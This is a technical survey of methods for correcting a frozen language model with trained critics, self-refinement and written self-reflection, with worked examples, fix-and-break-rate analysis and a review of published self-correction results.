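# Correcting a frozen language model with trained critics and written self-reflection

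## What it means to correct a model without changing it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how the text continues. Correcting a frozen model means getting better answers from it by changing its input, without changing the program. The new input may include a second model's comment on a wrong answer, or the first model's own account of why its last attempt failed. The more usual remedy in machine learning is further training, which changes the program to make the error less likely.

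### Weights, and reasons to leave them alone

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, it uses the text so far and its weights to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The weights are numbers set during training, and a model with "4B" in its name has about four billion of them. In a frozen model, the weights stay fixed after training, so the model's behavior depends only on its input, which can still change, and on random sampling.

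Users often have to correct a model without changing it, because many of the strongest models run only on their developers' machines. Customers send and receive text through a programming interface and never hold the weights. Some developers have also sold fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the developer trains a private version of the model on them. OpenAI gave notice in May 2026 that it is ending this service, and customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. A customer's forum post, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes the company's email as saying that existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

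The practical burden of further training is a weaker reason to leave a model frozen than it used to be. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) recalls that such training used to require an infrastructure team, a supply of graphics processors, and patience with failed runs. The company sells a service that takes over this work, so it has an interest in emphasizing the change, but such services do now exist for models with open weights. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) points out that each fine-tuned version is also another copy of the network to store. Adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a shared model, reduce this storage burden but don't remove it.

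Changing a model's weights can also do damage, because weights are not sorted by subject and training on one task can spoil another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports a case in a small model of 1.3 billion weights. After training on 400 billion tokens of code, the model solved 25.0% of HumanEval and 40.0% of MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. Its developers then trained it on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. Its general knowledge and reasoning scores rose, but its programming scores fell to 12.2% and 17.0%, which put HumanEval back exactly where it had been before the code training. When the developers mixed code and mathematics in a single run, the model kept its programming ability (29.3% and 39.4%). The damage was therefore avoidable, provided the developers knew beforehand which abilities to protect and had the data to do so. It also followed far more training than a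 correction would normally involve.

### One error and one comment

Let π(y | x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to problem x. If the model gives a wrong answer y₀, and someone appends this answer and a comment c to the input, the next answer comes from π(y | x, y₀, c). The function π and its weights are the same, but the input is different, so an answer that was improbable the first time may now be the most probable.

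A school problem from Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, makes this concrete. Jennifer takes 20 minutes to groom each of her two dogs, and she grooms them every day. How many hours does she spend on it in 30 days? The generator, meaning the model that does the task, answered with a short program:

```
a = 20*2
b = a*30
answer = b
```

The program prints 1200. An evaluator decides whether an attempt succeeded. Here it is an answer key, and it marks the program wrong because the answer is 20. A critic is a model that writes comments on the generator's work. A useful critique of this program might be "b is a number of minutes, but the question asks for hours." The generator receives the problem, its own program and the critique, and writes a new program with the lines `c = b/60` and `answer = c`. The evaluator checks the new answer, and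 the loop of attempt, feedback and revision continues until an answer passes or the budget runs out.

The critique locates the error, whereas the evaluator's verdict alone would not have shown whether it was in the number of dogs, the number of days or the units. But a mistaken critique also influences the generator's revision, and one that wrongly flagged the 30 could have led to a worse program than the original.

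In real use there is usually no answer key, so a system has to judge whether an answer is correct as well as explain any errors. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the critic does both. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a final judgment, and revision stops once the judgment is "correct". In one example, the generator had built its solution on a min-heap, a data structure that keeps the smallest item on top. The critic pointed out that the program read the heap incorrectly and handled queries inefficiently, and the generator rewrote it using a max-heap, which keeps the largest item on top.

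### Where a correction can live

The critique of Jennifer's program helps only in the conversation that contains it. In a later conversation, the same generator is just as likely to leave minutes unconverted.

Someone could instead save a note, such as "check which unit the question asks for", and add it to the input for later tasks. The weights are still frozen, but the correction outlasts the attempt that prompted it. Reflexion, a 2023 method, does this with self-reflections, which are the model's own written accounts of what went wrong.

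The correction can also be put into the weights by training the model on many such problems. The model then becomes more likely to do the conversion without a reminder, so the input stays short. But nobody can read the correction as they would a note, or delete it when it proves wrong.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language as feedback, also separates the methods by persistence, though it counts stored notes as an extension of feedback within a single attempt. Stored notes deserve their own category because they have their own problems, several of which the survey lists: a bad note spreads its mistake to later tasks, an old one misleads when circumstances change, a large collection needs a search system, and an attacker can plant false entries. The same feedback can also be used in more than one way. In the survey's example,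 a coding agent (a model that works in steps, using tools) reads the error messages from failed tests and repairs its patch. Later, its developers collect the successful and failed attempts and train the model on them.

### How reinforcement learning changes weights

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The model samples a complete attempt, or rollout, and the evaluator scores it. In the family of methods called policy gradient, the "policy" is simply the model in training, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks the update into two factors:

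Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here θ stands for the weights. The first factor, A, measures how good output y was. The second is the direction in which to adjust the weights to make y more likely. The adjustment makes y more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Over many thousands of outputs, these adjustments shift the model toward outputs that earn reward.

A could be the raw reward, but this makes the updates noisy. On an easy task, nearly every output earns a 1, so the update makes good and mediocre outputs alike more likely. It is better to subtract a baseline, the reward the model usually gets on that problem. The difference is called the advantage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns against interpreting the baseline as a penalty or an extra reward. As long as the baseline does not depend on the particular output, subtracting it reduces the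 noise without changing the average direction of the update.

In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method behind much early training of chat models, the baseline comes from a second network that learns to predict the reward. That network is typically about as large as the model itself, so it adds substantial memory and compute. The reinforcement learning literature also calls this network a "critic", although it outputs only a number. From here on, "critic" means only the model that writes comments.

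*DeepSeekMath* dispensed with the score-predicting network. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several outputs for the same input, scores them all, and uses the group's own average as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose that the outputs are four critiques of Jennifer's program, and that each earns 1 if the generator's revision prints 20, and 0 otherwise.

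| Critique | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The result is in minutes; convert it to hours." | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| "She has more than two dogs." | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| "The program looks correct." | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| "Divide by 60 before answering." | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and every reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the first and last critiques more likely and the other two less likely. If only the first had succeeded, the mean would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, giving that critique an advantage of about +1.73 and the three failures about −0.58 each. Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to training.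 Xie and colleagues consider this a benefit because it concentrates training on problems where the quality of the critique makes a difference.

GRPO gives every token in a critique the same advantage, so a remark that didn't help gets as much credit in a successful critique as the sentence that made it succeed. Only averaging over many groups separates the two. GRPO also uses clipping, which limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

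### Training the critic while the generator stays frozen

In the table, the critiques receive the advantages. The generator's revisions determine the rewards, but the update does not change the generator's weights. Xie and colleagues use this arrangement, and so does *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026), where the critic advises an agent partway through a task and receives the same reward as the agent at the end.

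A line of algebra shows why it works without access to the generator. Call the critic Qθ. The probability of seeing critique c followed by revision y is

Qθ(c | x, y₀) · π(y | x, y₀, c)

and its logarithm is a sum of two terms. Only the first contains θ, the critic's weights. The gradient of the second is zero, and the generator drops out of the calculation, just as the rules of a game drop out when one trains a player. The trainer needs to be able to send the generator text and score what comes back. An interface is enough.

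This arrangement makes a critique's reward noisy, because the generator may revise badly after a good critique or guess correctly after a useless one. Polezhaev and colleagues' method can reduce the noise by averaging the reward over several continuations from the same critique, but in their main experiments they ran only one continuation per critique and sampled 16 critiques at each point instead. Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, found its estimates of critique quality too noisy for stable training, and switched to GRPO.

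### Origins

Models that write critiques first drew attention as a way to help people judge answers that are laborious to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models on human demonstrations of several tasks at once, including summarizing some aspect of a passage, criticizing a summary, and rewriting it in light of the criticism. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. The researchers also had some writers plant a flaw in a summary. Readers caught the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The writers judged about the same share of the critiques valid in both conditions (73% and 71%), so the gain did not come from readers accepting more invalid critiques.

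The results on revision were more mixed. Large models improved their own summaries, but small models barely did. Revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model first chose the best of several critiques. Choosing the best of several revisions made without critiques seemed to work even better. The model was also not frozen in the sense used here, because the same weights had been trained to answer, criticize and revise.

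Welleck and colleagues separated the roles later that year. They kept the generator fixed and trained a second model, the corrector, to rewrite its answers without commenting on them. (In the original example, the corrector added the division by 60.) They collected many answers to each problem, paired worse answers with better ones, and trained the corrector to turn the worse into the better, favoring pairs with a large improvement and a small edit. They did not use reinforcement learning, which they considered infeasible for models available only through an interface. On GSM8k, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the corrector raised the accuracy of answers from a generator with 1.3 billion weights from 8.57% to 21.26%.

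The same corrector raised the score of a version of GPT-3, a model roughly a hundred times larger, from 36.80% to 45.00%, although it had trained only on the small generator's mistakes. This gain somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the corrector revised only answers already known to be wrong and so could not make a right answer wrong. In an experiment on easier arithmetic, written comments from GPT-3 raised the corrected score from 74.31% to 81.76%, but GPT-3 had access to the right solution when it wrote them.

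Several papers followed in 2023. Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, had a single model criticize and revise its own output without any training. Reflexion carried self-reflections from one attempt to the next. Akyürek and colleagues used policy gradient to train a critic for GPT-3, which is more than 200 times the critic's size. Huang and colleagues reported that such loops can make answers worse without outside feedback, and Xie and colleagues later cited this finding to argue for a trained critic.

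## Measuring whether a round of feedback helps

A correction loop that raises accuracy from 60% to 65% may have fixed five answers in every hundred and spoiled none, or fixed twenty and spoiled fifteen. The second loop would seriously harm a generator that was already 90% accurate. Recording whether each answer was right before and after revision distinguishes the two cases without extra model calls.

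### Fix rate and break rate

Let p be the share of answers that are right before a round of feedback. The fix rate f is the chance that the round turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the break rate b is the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The new accuracy consists of the right answers that survive and the wrong answers that get fixed:

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

The change is (1 − p)f − pb, so the round helps only if

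(1 − p)f > pb, which is the same as f > b · p/(1 − p)

Published papers use several names for the two rates, including "recovery and harm" and "correction and corruption". *Rethinking Video Agents* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, uses the terms "fixes" and "breaks", as this report does.

The multiplier p/(1 − p) grows quickly with accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives it as 3 for a model that is 75% accurate and 19 for one that is 95% accurate. At 90% accuracy it is 9, so if feedback breaks 5% of the model's right answers, it has to fix more than 45% of the wrong ones to raise accuracy. A critic that fixed only 30% would fix 3 of the 10 wrong answers in every hundred and break 4.5 of the 90 right ones, lowering accuracy to 88.5%.

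Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports such a case. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model trained to reason at length, first answered 1,220 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems correctly. Its revisions fixed 27 of the 99 wrong answers (27%) and broke 31 of the right ones (2.5%), for a net loss of four even though the fix rate was more than ten times the break rate. A difference of four could easily be chance, and a token limit cut off about half of the model's initial reasoning, so these results don't show the model at its best. On the same problems, Llama-3.1-8B broke 19% of its right answers, but its accuracy rose 25.5 points because it started with only 230 right answers and fixed 35% of the wrong ones.

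Both rates depend on which models are paired and on the mix of problems. Reitich showed Llama 3.2 a worked solution from Mistral for each of 500 arithmetic problems. Llama then corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and lost only 10 of its 173 right ones. When Reitich used average rates from a mixed set to predict accuracy on problems of a single difficulty, the predictions were off by an average of 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each difficulty reduced the error to 3.8 points.

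If the generator revises only the answers that a critic flags, each rate is the product of two probabilities. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) defines the fix rate as the chance of flagging a wrong answer times the chance that the revision then corrects it. The break rate is the chance of flagging a correct answer times the chance that the revision then makes it wrong. For example, if a critic catches 60% of errors and the generator fixes half of the errors it is shown, the fix rate is 30%. Better detection doesn't raise the fix rate if the generator lacks the knowledge to correct the errors.

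Accuracy alone doesn't show how many wrong answers a model fixed or how many right answers it broke. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reported that GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after revising its own work. Reitich shows that these totals are compatible with anything from no fixes and 8 breaks to 9 fixes and 17 breaks, so the fix rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

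### Repeating the round

Suppose that f and b stay the same from round to round. Revision is then a Markov chain with two states, right and wrong, in which an answer's next state depends only on its present one. Applying the formula for p′ repeatedly gives the accuracy after t rounds:

pₜ = L + (1 − f − b)ᵗ (p₀ − L), where L = f/(f + b)

L is the long-run accuracy, at which fixes and breaks cancel out. The break-even condition rearranges to p < L, so another round helps exactly when accuracy is below L. Accuracy ends up at L regardless of where it starts.

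Xie and colleagues used this model to simulate a weak and a strong critic for a generator that is right 10% of the time. The weak critic has f = 0.15 and b = 0.3, and the strong one has f = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The formula gives:

| Critic | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 20.5% | 26.3% | 29.5% | 33.3% |
| Strong | 10% | 36.0% | 51.6% | 61.0% | 75.0% |

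The weak critic doubles accuracy in one round even though its break rate is twice its fix rate. With a generator that starts at 50% accuracy, the same critic would lower it to 42.5%.

The simulation also used a judge to pick a final answer from all the attempts. The better of its two judges accepted 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the attempts are independent samples with 10% accuracy, only 28% of the answers this judge accepts are right, regardless of the number of samples. Sampling without critiques therefore leveled off early, and a strong critic paired with the worse judge could beat it. Xie and colleagues chose all these rates for illustration, and the rates they later measured were much less favorable.

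### A published result, round by round

Their measurements come from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The generator, Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 7.88% of them unaided. One round with their trained critic, CTRL, gained 4.73 points and lost 0.85, for a total of 11.76%. The paper defines the last two figures as fractions of the initially wrong and initially right programs, but the sum (7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76) works only if they are shares of all the problems. To get the rates, one has to divide:

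f = 4.73 / 92.12 = 5.1%

b = 0.85 / 7.88 = 10.8%

Even the trained critic had a break rate twice its fix rate. It produced a net gain because there were nearly twelve wrong programs for every right one. The break rate is imprecise because CodeContests has only 165 test problems, so a loss of 0.85 points, averaged over five runs, is one or two programs per run.

With these rates the long-run level is 32%. The predictions for later rounds are too high, and the error grows:

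| Rounds | Predicted from round 1 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.0% | 14.18% |
| 3 | 17.8% | 15.15% |
| 5 | 22.0% | 16.24% |

The main reason is that the first round removes the easiest errors. If ten of 100 wrong programs each have an even chance of being fixed in any round and the other ninety have none, the first round fixes about five, a fix rate of 5%. The second round starts with 95 wrong programs, only five of them fixable, so the fix rate falls to 2.6% even though no program has become harder to fix. In the CodeContests runs, if the break rate never rose above its first-round value, the fix rate was at most 4.2% in the second round and 2.9% in the third.

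*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* found large differences of this kind between problems when GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired their own code. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if another first attempt at the same problem had passed. The first revision produced 53% of the total improvement. Of the programs that never recovered, 38% to 49% stayed substantively the same for ten attempts, depending on how much of the history the model saw. The type of error also matters. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), models often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly, but mistakes in the algorithm remained difficult.

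CTRL's stopping rule probably contributes too, because a wrong program that the critic accepts is not revised again. The rule also prevents further revision of accepted programs that are correct, which helps explain why cumulative losses stayed below one point through all five rounds.

Constant rates do fit some loops. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated both rates from one round and used them to predict the next several. For Llama3-8B, the rates hardly changed, and the predicted curves stayed close to the measured ones over five rounds. Their procedure asked every question again in every round, showed the model only its latest answer, and had no critic to end the process early. For a loop with a critic, it is safer to measure as many rounds as one plans to run. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), which tested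 up to three rounds on two small Qwen3 models, the first round brought most of the gain, and the value of the later rounds depended on the model and the rule for accepting revisions.

### What else the same budget could buy

Revision uses extra computation, which tends to raise accuracy even without feedback. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) counts seven model calls in three rounds of Self-Refine, one for the first answer and two in each round for a criticism and a rewrite. A fair test compares feedback with four alternatives given the same budget: fresh samples with a selector, a majority vote, a plain request to revise and, for code, raw error messages.

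For a majority vote, the generator answers the question seven times independently, and the most common answer is chosen. *Sample More, Reflect Less* tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights and found that both Self-Refine and Reflexion did worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens. Huang and colleagues had earlier found that multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model criticize one another's answers, also did worse than repeated sampling. On GSM8K, three copies debating for two rounds produced nine responses per problem and scored 83.0%, while a vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

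Voting does not always beat refinement. In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), successive refinement beat parallel voting by 6.6 to 8.9 points when a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights answered difficult science questions, at every matched budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite on the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition. The voting baseline therefore has to be run on the task and model in question.

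Programs and essays rarely match word for word, so voting over them requires a way to group equivalent answers. The usual alternative is to draw fresh samples and use a test or a judge to select one. This selector should be as good as the one inside the correction loop, or the comparison will unfairly favor the loop. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026), a study of writing database queries, had GPT-4o-mini draw three candidates and keep the first that returned any result. This method scored 0.373 on a measure of similarity to the reference, compared with 0.418 for a single attempt and 0.438 for a correction loop with the same budget. The paper limits its conclusion to sampling with a weak selector.

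Two methods that draw the same number of samples can use different amounts of computation. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions to each problem, revised each one four times, and took a vote. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights scored 58.0% this way and 29.4% with a plain vote over eight samples. But each revision took three calls, so the method used 104 calls where the plain vote used eight. The number of calls is only an approximate measure of computation, because calls differ in length and model size. Bilal and colleagues estimate the computation for a call as twice the number of weights times the number of tokens read and written. By this estimate, a revision usually takes more computation than a fresh attempt, since the model also has to read the old answer and the critique, and a large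 critic uses more computation per token than a small one.

The same experiment shows why the baselines should include a plain request to revise, also called direct refinement. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critique but still let the model revise, it scored 55.6%, so the critique accounted for 2.4 of the 28.6 points gained over the plain vote. In the competition experiment, too, "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find problems and fix them. If a critic does no better than such a request, its comments are not producing the improvement.

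Raw error messages serve the same purpose for code. On CodeContests, they raised the score from 7.88% to 8.97% in one round, while critiques by the untrained generator raised it to 8.36%. CTRL's critiques, written without access to test results, raised it to 11.76%. The untrained generator's critiques also raised it to 11.76% when the generator had the test results before writing them. Someone who already has the tests might get the same first-round benefit without training anything.

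The first prompt should be written as carefully as the feedback prompt. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, and revision raised coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the original prompt did not clearly ask the model to use every concept. When they added that requirement, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

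### Stopping rules

Some early successes came from loops that checked every answer against the answer key and stopped as soon as it was right. As in the test of Welleck and colleagues' corrector on GPT-3, only wrong answers get revised, so the break rate is zero by construction. The accuracy after t rounds becomes

pₜ = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − f)ᵗ

which approaches 100% for any fix rate above zero, however useless the feedback.

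A model that is told its answer is wrong can improve its score by guessing. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) notes that on a four-option question, a random choice among the other three options will be right 33.3% of the time. Guessing could also explain most of an apparent gain that Huang and colleagues reproduced. GPT-3.5 answered 75.8% of CommonSenseQA correctly, and up to two rounds of revision, with the answer key used to flag wrong answers, raised this to 89.7%. The questions have five options, so two different random guesses among the remaining four would fix half of the errors and bring the score to 87.9%. Without the key, two rounds of revision lowered GPT-3.5's score to 41.8%.

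An experiment can fairly stop revising an answer once it passes a reliable check, if that check will also be available in use, as when a programmer already has a test suite. The sampling baseline should then use the same tests and draw fresh programs until one passes. The final score must come from different tests, because both methods used the first set to decide when to stop.

A system without such a verdict can try to predict which answers are worth revising. Zhang tested learned gates that make this choice from the first answer alone, and argues for comparing them with two baselines, keeping every answer and revising every answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a gate raised accuracy from 17.4% to 43.6%, but revising every answer reached 43.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference, the gate left accuracy at 56.1%, while revising every answer would have raised it to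 83.7%.

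## What models can and cannot correct unaided

Researchers use the word "reflection" for at least three procedures. A reasoning model, which writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, may recheck its work within that chain. A user or program may return a finished answer to the same model and ask for a second pass. Or the model may revise after outside feedback, such as a failed test or a critic's comment. The first two are intrinsic self-correction, meaning revision with no new information from outside the model. They require only computation, so it makes sense to measure what they achieve before training a critic.

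### The prompted second pass

Self-Refine, the best-known form of second pass, uses three prompts to make one frozen model answer a task, give feedback on its answer, and rewrite the answer using that feedback. The model repeats the feedback and rewrite steps for a set number of rounds, or stops earlier if it finds nothing left to fix. The method assumes that the model can find faults in a finished answer that it failed to avoid while writing it.

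Huang and colleagues doubted this. If a model can recognize the right answer, they asked, why doesn't it give that answer the first time? They used the same three steps on reasoning problems, with prompts from earlier papers that had reported gains. Those papers had used the answer key to decide when to stop. Without the key, the model itself had to decide whether to keep its answer, and accuracy on GSM8K fell:

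| Model | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Only GPT-3.5 answered all the problems. The others answered 200 each, so GPT-4-Turbo ended with three fewer correct answers and Llama-2 with 51 fewer. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to fix a mistake. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

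In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) attributed failed self-correction to the prompts and the sampling. In one example, GPT-3.5 is asked where one can find a snake in tall grass, and correctly picks "field". When the original prompts then tell it to find problems with this answer and improve it, it answers that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest". It keeps "field" when a neutral prompt tells it to verify whether the answer is the most appropriate one.

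Their argument about sampling concerns temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives probability α to the verdict "my answer is correct". At temperature T the probability becomes

α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T))

With α = 0.8, the model rejects its answer 20% of the time at temperature 1, about 6% of the time at temperature 0.5, and almost never when the temperature is close to zero. A low temperature therefore makes the model less likely to reject a right answer at random, but also less likely to reject a wrong answer with the same α.

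With neutral prompts and zero temperature, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA no longer collapsed after a second pass, but it hardly rose. At best, it went from 75.92% to 76.49%, a gain of seven questions out of 1,221. Liu and colleagues also tried a first prompt that did not ask for any reasoning. A second pass in which the model reasoned before giving its verdict then raised accuracy from 75.35% to 75.92%. This only made up for the weaker first prompt, since the model got the same score when the first prompt asked it to explain its reasoning.

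Prompts and temperature don't explain all of the earlier losses. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature, and one of their prompts simply asked the model to verify its answer and explain. With that prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's score on GSM8K fell by one problem in 200, but Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 41.5% after two rounds of self-correction.

Results from 2026 are more mixed than either title suggests. Zhang gave 29 open-weight models a second pass, which lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Zhang also compared five wordings of the request on BoolQ, using 11 models and keeping their first answers fixed. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it the least. Wordings that pushed harder for a change broke more additional answers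 than they fixed.

### Rechecking inside a chain of reasoning

Unlike the models in the 2023 test, today's reasoning models produce long chains of reasoning, in which they often write "wait" or "let me check" without being prompted to. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what these rechecks accomplish. They had a language model read each chain and mark every line that contained an answer to the question, and they counted everything after the first such line as reflection. Human raters approved 94% of a sample of 426 marked answers.

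The experiment covered eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion weights, using 3,427 reasoning chains from each on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the reflections did not change the answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

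The 2% figure understates how well rechecking works, because it is a share of all reflections, and most of them followed an answer that was already right. For a rough estimate of how often rechecking fixes a wrong answer, Kang and colleagues' work includes another experiment, in which they trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it reached a first answer. Stopping there cut token use by 30%, but average accuracy was 80.9% with the detector and 84.7% without it, so the later reasoning removed up to a fifth of the errors. The true share may be smaller, since the detector sometimes stops the model too early.

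Kang and colleagues' method cannot detect mistakes that the model catches before it reaches an answer, so their finding covers only what happens after an answer exists. *FoE* (2026) reports that when a reasoning chain contains several solutions, models reflect less often and less deeply in later solutions than in the first.

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 277,534 reasoning steps, mostly with an automatic labeler, into 17 categories such as checking a result, finding the cause of an error and changing strategy. Most of the reflection was checking, and most checks after an answer repeated the earlier reasoning. Through these checks, DeepSeek-R1 fixed only five wrong answers, all by correcting their format. QwQ, another open reasoning model, fixed none and changed three correct answers to wrong ones.

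Models rarely produced a useful diagnosis of their own errors, but it did happen. In one geometry problem, DeepSeek-R1 detected that the coordinates it was using gave a triangle an area of 81, although the problem gave part of that triangle an area of 288. It correctly inferred that the coordinates served only to draw the figure, and started again.

Chen and colleagues then tried to prompt such diagnosis. They took 62 chains in which a model had failed to correct itself, cut each one after its first wrong answer, and added instructions and examples for finding the cause and changing the approach. The models corrected 43 of the 62, a high rate (69%). But the researchers had used the answer key to choose only chains with wrong answers, so the test could not show whether the prompt would also lead models to change right answers to wrong ones. They also did not report how many chains a plain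 restart would have fixed.

Results for MiniMax-M2, a newer model, suggest that the quality of rechecking is changing. Its reasoning chains were more often correct when self-checking made up a larger share of them, which was not the case for the earlier models. This is only a correlation, and the newer model still checked results far more often than it looked for causes. Developers can also train a model to correct itself, but then it is no longer frozen.

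### Repeating the same mistake

Mathematics problems usually have one right answer, but in *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) chose a task with many acceptable answers and strict rules. They asked eight models for new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. The models had to either invent four such questions or find four existing trick questions that were not in the published tests.

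Three language models judged the results. The researchers then told the model that had produced them which items had failed, and asked it to reflect and replace those items. The share of valid items rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. It could not have fallen, because the model replaced only failed items. The model also had more help than it would get in intrinsic self-correction.

The fairest comparison for the retries is the success rate of the first attempts, since a model that ignored its reflection and started afresh would do about that well. Both rates follow from the published averages:

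| Task | First attempts that succeeded | Failed items that a retry fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Invent new questions | 17% | 13% |
| Find existing questions | 29% | 44% |

Reflection did no better than another try on invented questions, but on existing questions it helped, or at least knowing which items had failed did. Asking the model just to replace the failed items, with no reflection, worked about as well as reflections written as instructions or keywords. Reflections that explained the failure worked best, by roughly one item.

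When a retry failed, it failed for the same kind of reason as the original 85.4% of the time. A few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced a match 74.7% of the time, so the observed rate is only about 11 points above chance. The judges also agreed only moderately with human raters, so some of the labels behind these figures are wrong.

A model's reflection can sound sensible and still not correct the error. OpenAI's o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads doubling in number and stated that it was not part of the test, although it is one of the test's standard items. On the retry, the model defended the choice and submitted the riddle again. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that, in six frontier models, a model's explanation of its own error can disagree with its accuracy and confidence in other sessions. A plausible explanation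 is therefore weak evidence that the model has found the cause of its error.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A second pass can fail because the model does not find the error or because it cannot repair it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes in *RefineBench*. Its 1,000 problems range from mathematics to law and essay writing, and an answer passes only if it meets all of the roughly ten yes-or-no criteria on that problem's checklist.

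The 34 models barely improved over five turns without help. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 29.5% to 31.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 8.1% to 7.9%. When the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the checklist of criteria after its first answer, without explaining how to meet them, it reached 75.8% by the fifth turn. Llama-3.1-70B reached 48.2% with the checklist and 4.6% without it. In another test, models that received only half of the criteria as feedback addressed those but still struggled with the rest.

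Lee and colleagues conclude that the models could make the repairs but could not tell what needed repair. This is probably right, though the size of the effect is uncertain. They wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so a criterion may reveal part of the solution. They also did not test a first attempt with the checklist in the prompt. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with required concepts, stating the requirement at the start worked better than revision.

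Models that recognize more of their arithmetic errors do not necessarily correct more of them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models their own wrong solutions to grade-school math problems. GPT-3.5 recognized 82% of its solutions as wrong but corrected only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognized 10% and corrected 29%, presumably by solving the problems again. Because Li used only wrong solutions, a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100% on recognition.

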